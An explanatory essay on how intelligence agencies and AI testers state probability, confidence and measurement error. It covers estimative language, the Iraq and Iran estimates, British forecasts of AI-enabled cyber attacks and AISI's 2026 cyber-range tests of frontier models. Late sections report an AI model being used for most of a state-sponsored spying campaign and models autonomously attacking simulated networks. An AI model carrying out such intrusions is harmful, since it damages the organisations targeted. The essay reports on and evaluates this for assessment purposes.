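# How governments express confidence and uncertainty in assessments of frontier AI capabilities

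## Likelihood, confidence and measurement error

Governments now publish judgments on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Officials assess what the models can do, what harm they could help someone do, and how far one country's models trail another's. They also state how sure they are, in several ways. Some use probability words with fixed percentage ranges. Some rate their confidence as high, moderate or low. Others give a statistical interval around a test score, or state only a lower bound, a finding that a model can do at least this much. Intelligence agencies developed most of these conventions long before frontier AI existed, over decades of writing about foreign armies and weapons programmes, with mixed results.

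Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests frontier models, as does the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, instead produces forecasts such as *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025). Its assessors combine classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic material and open sources, and use the official British scale of probability words for every judgment in these forecasts. The US intelligence agencies report each year through the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them. The *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) has a separate section on AI. An international panel of scientists also reviews published research for governments.

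Suppose one of these bodies writes that criminals will use a certain model to break into a hospital's network within a year. An official can be unsure of that forecast in at least four ways. The first is likelihood, which is how probable the break-in is. The second is usually called analytic confidence and concerns the quality of the basis for the estimate. One analyst might give even odds after studying a thousand similar cases, while another gives even odds because they have no idea, and will move to 80 percent after a single new report. The third is measurement error. If the forecast relies on a test in which the model broke into a simulated network six times out of ten, ten more attempts might bring four successes or eight. The fourth concerns elicitation, the testers' term for drawing out a model's full ability. They may have given the model poor tools or too little computing time, in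 which case six out of ten understates what it can do.

### Words for likelihood

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies judged that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states "should be considered a serious possibility" that year. Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that oversaw such estimates, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the board had in mind. Kent replied that they were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the planner, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean something much less likely. Kent then asked the other board members, all of whom had agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

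Kent drew up a table of odds with Max Foster, a lawyer and fellow board member. They abandoned their first version, which had eleven grades, because the evidence could never support such fine distinctions. The second had five: almost certain (93 percent, give or take 6), probable (75, give or take 12), chances about even (50, give or take 10), probably not (30, give or take 10) and almost certainly not (7, give or take 5). They reserved the word "possible" for important things on which nobody could set odds, and ruled out putting any adjective in front of it. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the poets, rejected this approach. They argued that a writer on speculative matters can convey only a general sense, that such definitions give language a false precision, and that many readers will miss the exact meaning however carefully the writer defines it. Kent admitted that the complaint about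 readers was partly right, and dropped the idea of printing the table in the back of every estimate.

*The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* (David Wark, 1964) reports a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers in the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. The analysts' questionnaire listed 41 expressions, and for each they chose a figure from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten or marked it as impossible to quantify. Wark counted a consensus where at least 70 percent of the answers fell within ten points of the most common one and fewer than a fifth of respondents marked the expression as impossible to quantify. Sixteen of the 41 expressions met both criteria. For "almost certainly", 99 percent of the analysts were within ten points of 90, and for "probably", 90 percent were within ten points of 75. Agreement was lower for "possibly", at 53 percent, and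 for "serious possibility", the phrase from the Yugoslav estimate, at 49 percent, with answers spread mainly between 25 and 95. Policy officers, who act on these words, tended to attach lower odds to them than analysts did. The survey was informal and Wark could not exclude some collusion within offices, but the results fairly clearly support Kent's case for attaching numerical odds to a dozen or so of the expressions, and not to most of the rest.

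Agencies can also express uncertainty in numbers instead of words. In the 1970s Samuel Wilson, director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, wondered why analysts could not give percentages as weather forecasters did. *If the Weatherman Can*, by James Marchio, takes its title from that question. The agency tried percentages in 1976, according to a paper from the National Intelligence University, the US intelligence agencies' own college. Analysts gave a percentage for the chance that a judgment was right and a letter for their trust in the source material. The agency dropped the trial, although some of its later products still gave numerical odds.

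According to Defence Intelligence's *Communicating probability* (2023), analysts at Britain's defence ministry developed a shared, fixed scale for expressing probability in the early 2000s, and analysts across British intelligence assessment now use an updated version. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, a post the government created in 2005, maintains the scale for over 1,700 analysts, by the Joint Intelligence Organisation's estimate. The ranges below come from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

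| British term | Range |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10% to about 20% |
| Unlikely | about 25% to about 35% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to below 50% |
| Likely or probable | about 55% to about 75% |
| Highly likely | about 80% to about 90% |
| Almost certain | about 95% to below 100% |

Defence Intelligence deliberately left gaps between the ranges to avoid a false impression of accuracy. As a side effect, British analysts have no term for an even chance, because "realistic possibility" ends below 50 percent and "likely" begins at about 55.

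Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015, with later technical amendments), defines the American scale. The scale has two sets of terms for the same seven ranges of probability.

| First set of terms | Second set of terms | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
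| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts must choose one set of terms or, if they mix the two, add a disclaimer that the paired terms mean the same. The ranges on the American scale touch, so a 20 percent chance can be either "very unlikely" or "unlikely". The British scale is similar but does not quite match. It calls a 40 percent chance a "realistic possibility", while the American scale calls it "unlikely", and someone reading assessments from both countries could easily mistake this for a disagreement. An American analyst who had written and edited thousands of assessments argued in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, that only a tiny percentage of them used the directive's framework, which the analyst considered too restrictive and cumbersome. This is one insider's experience and may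 not be typical.

### What readers make of them

A fixed scale helps only if the reader knows it. Wark's respondents most often put "almost certainly" at 90 percent, while both governments now reserve the term for 95 percent and above. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* that many organisations have issued such lexicons but few have tested them. They instead derived the ranges from evidence of how people understand the phrases. For climate science, this produced four phrases that cover 0 to 100 percent without gaps or overlaps and that conveyed the intended meaning better than the climate panel's official list. They then applied a similar method to intelligence terms, with analysts of varying experience.

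A simpler remedy is to keep the words and print the numbers next to them. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested this in an online experiment with 924 participants, using the terms of Directive 203. Some participants read sentences with the range in brackets, as in "X is very unlikely (05–20%)". Others could open the full table with a click or see the range by hovering over the term, and a control group saw only the words. Only the brackets made a substantial difference. On average, readers' interpretations agreed with the official range 66 percent of the time with brackets and 32 percent without any guidance. Most published assessments offer roughly the equivalent of the clickable table, which helped little.

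An experiment with NATO's scale gave a similar result. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, which also re-analyses data from Wintle and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 1,202 online participants read an invented intelligence assessment that expressed probabilities in words alone, words with numerical ranges, or ranges alone. Participants' interpretations agreed significantly better with the standard in both versions that had numbers, so clarity does not justify keeping the words.

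A word such as "unlikely" can mislead readers even when a number accompanies it. Earlier research had found that people associate "improbable" with things that have never happened, such as an exam grade that no student in the class received. Jenkins and colleagues then tested four versions of one statement: "unlikely", "20% chance", "unlikely [20% chance]" and "20% chance [unlikely]". According to *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, readers who saw the word first tended to pick outcomes at the very end of the possible range or beyond it. When the number came first, their answers spread fairly evenly on both sides of the correct one. Kent made a similar observation in a 1964 footnote, remarking that a 30 percent chance of something dangerous is highly significant but that "unlikely" makes it sound unimportant.

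The British government says it uses words because an exact figure such as 55 percent would look too precise, given that most intelligence judgments do not come from quantitative data. This is a fair objection to a single figure, but a much weaker one to a printed range, which is what the experiments tested. The participants in those experiments were recruited online and read short invented passages, so the results may not apply to a minister whose briefing team can explain a term. Members of the public reading an assessment on a website are in much the same position as the participants.

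### Confidence, Iraq and Iran

Likelihood words don't show how much evidence supports a judgment, so both governments also rate their confidence as high, moderate or low. The fullest American definitions are in a text box in ODNI's *Iran* (2007), the published part of an estimate of Iran's nuclear programme. High confidence generally means that the analysts have high-quality information, or that the nature of the question allows a solid judgment, though such a judgment can still be wrong. Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced, but not good enough or well enough corroborated for high confidence. Low confidence means that the information is questionable or too fragmentary for firm inferences, or that the analysts have serious concerns about the sources. Directive 203 mentions confidence levels without defining them, so the agencies have set their own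 criteria, which differ. British analysts choose a rating by weighing their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and fast-moving the subject is. They also state where the remaining doubt comes from.

The Americans wrote these definitions down because of a 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Members of the Senate intelligence committee requested it that September, while Congress was debating military action. They asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' most authoritative joint judgment. The agencies had never produced one devoted to this subject, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*. These estimates normally take at least several months, but the agencies finished this one at the start of October.

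The agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. A box in the estimate sorted the main findings by confidence. The agencies had high confidence in all the entries on chemical weapons that the Senate committee later reprinted: that Iraq possessed banned chemical and biological weapons and missiles, that it was continuing and in some areas expanding its programmes, and that the agencies were failing to detect portions of them. Among the nuclear entries the committee reprinted, the only one at moderate confidence was that Iraq had no nuclear weapon yet but was likely to have one between 2007 and 2009. After the invasion, the United States and its allies found no such weapons. A presidential commission concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgments on the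 subject.

The high confidence rested partly on procurement, such as Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes that the agencies linked to uranium enrichment, and on reports of mobile facilities for making biological agents. To a large extent it also rested on history. Inspections and other evidence after the 1991 Gulf War had shown how much Iraq had hidden, and the analysts interpreted their thin current information in that light. In the National Intelligence Council's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) they admit that they "lack specific information on many key aspects" of the programmes, and attribute their limited view to Iraqi denial and deception. That reasoning is not absurd, but it treats missing evidence as support for the conclusion, so hardly any observation can lower the confidence of analysts who accept it. A "high" would have been hard to defend under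 the 2007 definitions, but the 2002 estimate, as the National Intelligence University noted, used confidence language without explaining it.

A week before the vote on the use of force, the CIA released an unclassified version of the estimate. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a Washington think tank, later found striking differences between this public version and the declassified parts of the original, and considered the public version a misrepresentation by the intelligence agencies themselves.

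Congress responded in 2004 with a law requiring reviewers to check, among other things, whether intelligence products "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence". The first version of Directive 203 followed in June 2007. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the estimates, began printing its definitions in every one, and the heads of the collecting agencies had to write assessments of their own sources' strengths and weaknesses. The Iran estimate of November 2007 was the most prominent early product of these rules. *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013) reconstructs how it came about.

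In June 2007, the US intelligence agencies had a nearly final draft that largely repeated their 2005 assessment, made with high confidence, that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. When new intelligence arrived, they reviewed it together with the old information and took particular care to consider whether Iran had planted it. The finished estimate ran to 140 pages, with 1,500 source notes and an annex of alternative explanations. A separate staff reviewed the draft, and the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, spent several afternoons making the two officials responsible prove their case. In the estimate's first sentence, the agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003. They had moderate confidence that Iran had not restarted it by mid-2007, and wrote that they did not know whether Iran ultimately intended to build weapons.

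The step down from high to moderate confidence reflects the limits of what the agencies could observe. Critics asked how quickly they would notice a restart if they had needed four years to notice the halt, and the council itself was not sure that it would notice soon. The published text also records that the Department of Energy and the council had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the entire programme. According to Treverton, the agencies repeated the main findings many times up to early 2012, and later information tended to confirm them, though this is largely the agencies' judgement of their own work. The Iraq assessment used the same label, "high confidence", which does not show how the two assessments differed in the time taken, the checks on sources and how seriously the agencies considered rival explanations.

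Even with the estimate's careful wording, a reader could understand the confidence level and still mistake which claim it applied to. The estimate was written for officials who knew the subject, but President Bush, who called the opening judgment "eye-popping", declassified the summary within days. The public debate overlooked the companion judgment that Iran was keeping the option of a weapon open. It also overlooked a footnote that limited "nuclear weapons program" to design work, weaponization and covert uranium work. That definition excluded Iran's declared uranium enrichment, which was the subject of the United Nations sanctions and would determine how quickly Iran could build a bomb.

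The estimate also contains sentences that today's rules forbid. It judges "with moderate confidence" that Iran "probably" would be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon between 2010 and 2015, and elsewhere it combines low confidence with "probably". Such pairs are hard to interpret, and some readers will be tempted to use one to discount the other. Senior officials complained about the confusion, and in 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, told analysts on the main products to state the two separately. Since January 2015, Directive 203 has barred all analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood for an event in the same sentence.

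Likelihood and confidence are not fully independent, even when stated in separate sentences, because they draw on the same facts. An extreme probability needs strong evidence, while a middling one is compatible with strong or weak evidence. In an invented example from the National Intelligence University, an analyst can sensibly say with moderate confidence that "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow", but not with low confidence that it almost certainly will, because nobody can be nearly sure based on evidence they distrust. The university's paper, written around 2019, found that the agencies still disagreed on the criteria and that "moderate" seemed to have become the default for most products. It asked colleagues to choose between better guidance, a more rigorous version of the scale, a replacement and no change.

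### Measurement error and elicitation

Testers of AI models have something that analysts of Iran did not, a procedure they can repeat. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of *n* attempts, and *n* is large, the usual 95 percent confidence interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Sixty successes in 100 attempts give a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 percent, plus or minus about ten points. For six successes in ten attempts the formula is unreliable, and the Wilson interval, which is better suited to small samples, gives roughly 31 to 83 percent, a weak basis for policy. Testers need about four times as many attempts to halve the width of an interval. The 95 percent means that if testers repeated the whole exercise many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the model's true success rate on that test.

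The word "confidence" here has a very different meaning from the one intelligence agencies give it, though the two uses have a common origin. In the 1950s, American analysts attached degrees of confidence to estimates of quantities such as Soviet production, much like a statistical margin of error. The term later spread to judgments that weren't based on a sample, and some critics still object that the agencies adopted a statistical tool for judgments that involve no statistics.

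A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. If the model was trained on the test's answers, or if the simulated network has no defenders watching it, the score can be too high by any amount without the interval becoming wider. A hundred attempts at one task let testers estimate the success rate on that task precisely, but don't show whether the model would fail at a slightly different one. To find that out, testers need many tasks. Because a model's results on related tasks tend to be correlated, fifty similar tasks provide less information than fifty unrelated ones.

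Repeating a test does not correct for weak elicitation. A test score depends on both the model and the set-up, which includes the instructions, the software tools the model may use, the number of tries and the computing budget. A success shows that the model can do the task under those conditions, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to elicit it, and a determined user with more time and money might succeed. Weak elicitation therefore leads testers to underestimate the model, which is why they often describe a result as a lower bound. The bound holds for the test, and it applies to real targets only as far as the test resembles them. It can also go out of date without any change to the model, once someone builds better tools around it.

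## British forecasts of AI-enabled cyber attacks, 2024 to 2026

The NCSC published formal assessments of how AI will change cyber attacks in January 2024, May 2025 and November 2026. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, gave another forecast in a lecture in June 2026, and the agency's annual report that November contained several more. The main judgments use terms from the British probability scale.

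| Date | Judgment | Term | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI will increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks | Almost certainly | Two years |
| January 2024 | Easier access for novices will add to the global ransomware threat | Likely | Two years |
| January 2024 | Attackers will achieve more advanced uses of AI | Unlikely | Before 2025 |
| May 2025 | AI tools will make attackers better at exploiting known flaws | Almost certainly | By 2027 |
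| May 2025 | AI tools will give more states and groups the ability to break into networks | Highly likely | None given |
| May 2025 | Attackers will develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | Unlikely | To 2027 |
| June 2026 | Attackers will use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure | Likely | By 2028 |
| November 2026 | A ransomware attack on critical infrastructure will involve AI-powered malware | Highly likely | By 2028 |
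| November 2026 | China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations | Highly likely | By 2028 |

All three assessments, including the newest, the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), draw on the same mix of classified, industry, academic and open sources. The 2024 and 2025 assessments do not link individual judgments to any of these sources, so an outsider cannot tell whether a given "almost certainly" comes from an intercepted conversation or a published paper. Tech Monitor reported that Pat McFadden, the minister who launched the 2025 assessment, said the government was declassifying an intelligence assessment, so some of the evidence is presumably secret. Horne gave the June lecture at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, whose summary, *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, attributes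 the forecast to the NCSC without naming any sources.

### The 2024 forecast

The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* forecasts that AI will help some attackers much more than others. A table divides attackers into three groups, from the most capable states down to novice criminals and hacktivists. It grades the uplift, meaning the extra capability that AI would provide, for each group in five activities. Novices get the top grade, "significant uplift", for phishing and other ways of tricking people. The assessment does not define the grades, and few readers would guess that "moderate uplift" ranks below "uplift". The entry for the most capable states' malware and exploits is "realistic possibility of uplift", which gives a probability, while the other cells give a size.

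The assessors assumed throughout that no significant breakthrough in transformative AI would occur in the period. They gave artificial general intelligence as an example and wrote that the assumption needed to stay under review. Some of their judgments cover "the next two years", some "the next eighteen months", and others run "to 2025", which could mean the start or the end of that year.

The forecasts covered the two years to January 2026. The assessors had said that a rise in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers had managed to harness AI. *UK faces surge in major cyber attacks, NCSC warns* (Kaye) reported that the NCSC handled 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to September 2025, up from 89 the year before. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reported only 80 in the year to August 2026. Judged by these counts, the assessors' indicator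 would imply that attackers harnessed AI in 2025 and then lost the ability to do so, which is implausible.

The yearly counts may not be comparable. Daily Maverick (2026) reports that Horne told a conference in April 2026 that the agency was still handling about four nationally significant incidents a week. At that rate it would have passed 80 in January, with seven months of the reporting year to go. Horne may have been quoting the previous year's average, or the agency may have changed how it grades incidents. The second explanation has some support, because the nationally significant share was nearly half in 2025 (204 of 429 incidents, according to POST, the British Parliament's research office) and less than a quarter in 2026 (80 of the 337 incidents that needed the agency's support). Even a consistent series would not separate attacks that used AI from those that did not.

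Other evidence suggests that AI contributed to the increase. According to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird, the NCSC reported in its 2025 annual review that attackers had used AI to automate stages of an attack and to run fully automated spear-phishing campaigns, which send tailored deceptive messages to chosen people. The main judgment of 2024 was therefore probably right about the direction. However, how much of the increase came from AI is unknown, and this evidence comes from the agency that made the forecast.

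The 2024 judgment best supported by later evidence had no probability term. The assessors wrote that the threat up to 2025 would come from improved versions of existing techniques. Constantin reported that the 2026 review found most successful attacks still relied on known flaws in internet-facing systems, stolen credentials and social engineering, and that 88 percent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways. The judgment that more advanced uses were "unlikely to be realised before 2025" is much harder to check, because the assessors' example was a leading state generating advanced malware, which that state would have every reason to keep secret.

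### The 2025 text

By May 2025 the NCSC's main concern had moved from phishing to software flaws. It judged that the most significant development would highly likely come from AI-assisted discovery and exploitation of these flaws. It also judged it highly likely that AI would help skilled attackers with zero-days, which are flaws that have no fix yet. In 2024 it had seen only a realistic possibility that AI would help the most capable states with malware and exploits. The later deadline explains only part of this increase.

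The assessors used the scale's terms 36 times in a few pages. The count below leaves out two uses of "likely" in the definition of a zero-day. Seven judgments appear in both the summary and the body, and the last column counts each of them once.

| Term | All uses | Without repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain(ly) | 19 | 14 |
| Highly likely | 10 | 9 |
| Likely | 3 | 3 |
| Realistic possibility | 2 | 1 |
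| Unlikely | 1 | 1 |
| Highly unlikely | 0 | 0 |
| Remote chance | 1 | 1 |

Of the 29 distinct uses, 23 are in the top two grades, which mean a probability of about 80 percent or above. Many of the claims are very safe, so the high grades don't necessarily show that the NCSC knows a great deal about the subject. The NCSC wrote that keeping pace with frontier AI "will almost certainly be critical to cyber resilience for the decade to come". No event in the next ten years could show this to be false, because nobody has defined "critical" or "keeping pace". The judgment that insufficient cyber security will almost certainly increase attackers' opportunities would be true in any year, with or without AI. Another "almost certainly" statement, that organisations using AI will need to keep their security measures up to date, is advice rather than a forecast.

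An outsider could score some of the claims. The assessors wrote that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had already shrunk to days and would almost certainly shrink further. Anyone with a consistent set of dates could test that, though the assessment doesn't specify one. The assessors also saw a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027, and concluded that a divide between well-defended and vulnerable systems was almost certain. The two judgments are consistent, since "remote chance" means up to about 5 percent and "almost certain" means about 95 percent or more. The judgment looks right so far. By mid-2026, according to CyberScoop's *Intel agencies*, Anthropic and OpenAI were running programmes that gave selected organisations access to AI for defence, which is far from universal access.

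The most useful forecast in the text is the NCSC's judgement that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" are "unlikely to 2027". It names an event that would clearly break with the past, and it could turn out wrong. On the British scale "unlikely" means about 25 to 35 percent, which is probably a higher chance than most readers took from the word. Anyone scoring the forecast would still have to decide what counts as "advanced" and whether "to 2027" includes 2027.

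By the end of 2025, reported cases had come fairly close to a fully automated attack. The automated phishing and automated stages in the NCSC's 2025 review were only parts of an attack. In November 2025, however, the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model for an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the work in a spying campaign, with people making a few important decisions. That campaign does not by itself contradict the forecast, since the NCSC had expected skilled people to "remain in the loop", but it suggests that attackers were close to full automation with more than a year of the forecast period left.

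The assessors also warned that "technical surprise is likely", which means a 55 to 75 percent chance on their scale, but they did not define a surprise. The warning replaced the 2024 assumption of no breakthrough and is more honest, because a forecaster who assumes there will be no breakthrough has an excuse if one occurs. A surprise in AI would most likely make attackers more capable, so it would probably not undermine the many forecasts that the threat will grow, but it could undermine the forecast that full automation is "unlikely". It is unclear from the text whether the assessors had already allowed for surprises in that forecast.

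One judgment is explicitly conditional. "Assuming a lag, or no change" in defences, the assessors saw a realistic possibility (40 to just under 50 percent) that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027. If defences improve promptly, nobody can score this forecast. The figure is also surprisingly low, because the same assessors were almost certain that AI would improve attackers' ability to exploit known flaws. If attackers improve while defences stand still, critical systems become more vulnerable more or less by definition. The assessors may have had a narrower event in mind, but they didn't describe it.

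Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 assessment contains a confidence rating, so a hospital deciding whether to plan for fully automated attacks cannot tell whether "unlikely" reflects a careful study of attackers' tools or a rough guess about a field where the assessors expected surprises.

### Two forecasts for 2028

In June 2026 Horne said that by 2028 attackers will "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical national infrastructure. Five months later the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that AI-powered malware would feature in a ransomware attack on that infrastructure, also by 2028. The two forecasts cover different events, so the gap of some 20 points between the two terms does not show that the agency raised its estimate. The June forecast requires attacks at scale across infrastructure, while a single ransomware attack would satisfy the November one.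 However, the November forecast requires AI-powered malware, which the June forecast does not mention.

The same caution applies to comparisons with 2025. That year the NCSC used "almost certainly" for attackers' *ability* to exploit known flaws by 2027, while Horne used "likely" for their actual use of AI to do so, in one sector and at scale. Because Horne's weaker word describes a more demanding event, it doesn't show that confidence fell. In 2025 the NCSC was also almost certain that attackers were already using AI, and in 2026 it judged that states would highly likely do so "routinely" by 2028. The only new claim in that forecast is that the use would be routine, and the passage that Constantin quotes from the annual report doesn't say how much use would qualify.

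In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the AI chapter of its annual report, the NCSC judged that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally and highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. It wrote something similar about existing techniques in 2024 and 2025.

### Scoring "highly likely"

The usual way to score a probability forecast is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a single yes-or-no event it is the squared error

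(*f* − *o*)²,

where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent always gets 0.25. To score a verbal forecast, someone first has to turn the words into a number. "Highly likely" covers about 80 to 90 percent, so the middle of the range, 85, is a reasonable choice. For the forecast of a ransomware attack with AI-powered malware, the scores are as follows.

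| Probability used | Attack happens by 2028 | No attack by 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 85% | 0.0225 | 0.7225 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

The NCSC would do very well if the attack happens and very badly if it doesn't, but neither result would show that 85 percent was the right number. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they put at 85 percent happen about 85 percent of the time, so calibration has to be judged over many forecasts. If one agency's "highly likely" events happen 85 percent of the time and another's only 60 percent, a single success is only about 1.4 times as likely for the first agency as for the second. A single failure is somewhat more informative, because it is about 2.7 times as likely for the second agency, but even a well-calibrated agency should expect one in about every seven such forecasts.

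Twenty independent forecasts would make the two agencies easier to tell apart. The better agency would get at least 14 right about 98 percent of the time, and the worse one about 25 percent of the time. But the NCSC's forecasts are far from independent. Nearly all the "highly likely" judgments of May 2025 depend on AI continuing to make attackers more capable, so they will tend to succeed or fail together. Only a handful of these judgments are precise enough to score.

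People could also disagree about whether the ransomware forecast came true. "By 2028" could mean before 1 January 2028, about 14 months after publication, or before the end of that year, about 26 months after. "AI-powered malware" might mean malware that consults a model during the attack, or any malware that a criminal wrote with an AI assistant. Under the looser definition, the attack may already have occurred without anyone knowing, because investigators who recover malware often cannot tell how its author wrote it. A victim might also pay the ransom and never disclose the attack, in which case anyone scoring the forecast from public information would wrongly record it as a failure.

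### "Months, not years"

The Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026), from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, published a joint statement on 22 June 2026, signed by Horne and five other officials. The agencies wrote that frontier AI models "are anticipated to exceed current industry expectations" and would fundamentally transform cyber attack and defence. They added, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

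The statement uses no probability terms, whether from the British scale, the American one or any other, and gives no confidence ratings or sources. Most of it is advice to company boards about patching, old systems and access controls. Its one forecast, that the models will exceed expectations in "months", cannot be scored because it does not specify whose expectations, by how much or by what date.

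Press accounts gave the sentence a more definite meaning than it has. CyberScoop reported that AI models capable of wreaking havoc were "months away" from being publicly available, and that the agencies expected such hacking abilities to become broadly available within the year. The agencies' statement does not contain the words "months away" or discuss when such abilities will reach the public. The prediction may well be sensible, and CyberScoop noted that freely available models have run some six to eight months behind the leading companies. iTnews' *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks* interpreted the same sentence as referring to the time left to act. In the original, "the timeline" most naturally refers to the transformation of cyber capabilities, though the wording is loose enough that either outlet could defend its reading.

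The head of the NCSC thus endorsed two forecasts in the same month, only one of which had a defined probability. He mixed the two styles again when he launched the annual report in November, speaking of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. "Real prospect" sounds like "realistic possibility", but only the latter is on the scale, so readers cannot tell whether Horne meant 45 percent.

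### How the terms changed in public

The NCSC has stated its forecasts less precisely in its publicity than in its assessments. In January 2024 its assessors wrote that easier access for novices would "likely" contribute to the ransomware threat, but the NCSC said in its press release that it "will contribute". In May 2025 the assessors were almost certain of a divide between well-defended and vulnerable systems, and the NCSC announced that a divide "will emerge". *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC's press release on the 2026 annual report, has a headline about Britain "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". It gives no probability and broadens a forecast of one ransomware attack to attacks in general.

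Journalists and trade bodies made the official forecasts sound more certain in some cases and less certain in others. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, a Reuters report, correctly uses "highly likely" in its text, but its headline makes the attack sound almost certain. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* opens with "strongly expected" and later quotes the official term, but says without qualification that Russia and China will routinely use AI. *NCSC Annual Review*, by the trade association techUK, weakened the ransomware forecast to "likely". At 65 percent, the middle of the range for "likely", the forecast would get a Brier score of 0.1225 if the attack happens, more than five times the penalty at 85 percent.

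Some accounts of the 2025 assessment also understated its confidence. Tech Monitor changed "almost certainly" to "likely" in the judgment on known flaws. Even an official from GCHQ, the NCSC's parent agency, told an interviewer in BCS's *Securing the age of AI* that AI was "highly likely" to shorten the time to exploitation further, instead of using the assessment's "almost certainly".

Changing the forecast event or its date can mislead readers more than a change of one grade. City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK's national infrastructure* suggested that the time to exploitation could shrink to hours, a figure absent from the assessment. The News International's *AI malware attacks likely within 2 years* changed the ransomware deadline from "by 2028" to "before 2028", which rules out reading it as the end of 2028. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming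 for UK firms* said that British infrastructure was likely to suffer repeated AI-powered attacks, probably from hostile states. The NCSC had forecast a ransomware attack, a crime usually committed for money, so a single attack by a criminal gang before the deadline would fulfil its forecast but not ITPro's version.

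## The AI Security Institute's cyber tests in 2026

AISI has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023, whereas the NCSC forecasts what attackers will do with AI. AISI began by questioning models in chats and moved on to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a target system to find a hidden piece of data. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, the best model succeeded 73 percent of the time. Each challenge covers one skill in isolation, so AISI also built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. AISI attached several caveats to its range results during 2026 and soon learned from later tests which ones mattered.

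### April: "at least capable"

The range called The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones, and AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The seven unfinished attempts must therefore have averaged about 18 steps, not far above the average of 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

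AISI concluded that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once it had network access. This is a lower bound, and one complete attempt is enough to support it, since no model gets through 32 steps by luck. But "capable" doesn't specify how often the model succeeds. AISI could have written the same sentence after one success in ten attempts or after ten, and a bank's head of security would plan differently in those two cases.

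Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes operational technology, the equipment that runs industrial plant. The model had got stuck in the range's ordinary computer systems, so its attempts hardly tested its skill with industrial equipment. AISI therefore warned against concluding from the failure that the model posed little threat to factories and power stations. A small number of failures is also weak evidence, since even ten failures in ten attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 31 percent. In May a newer version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

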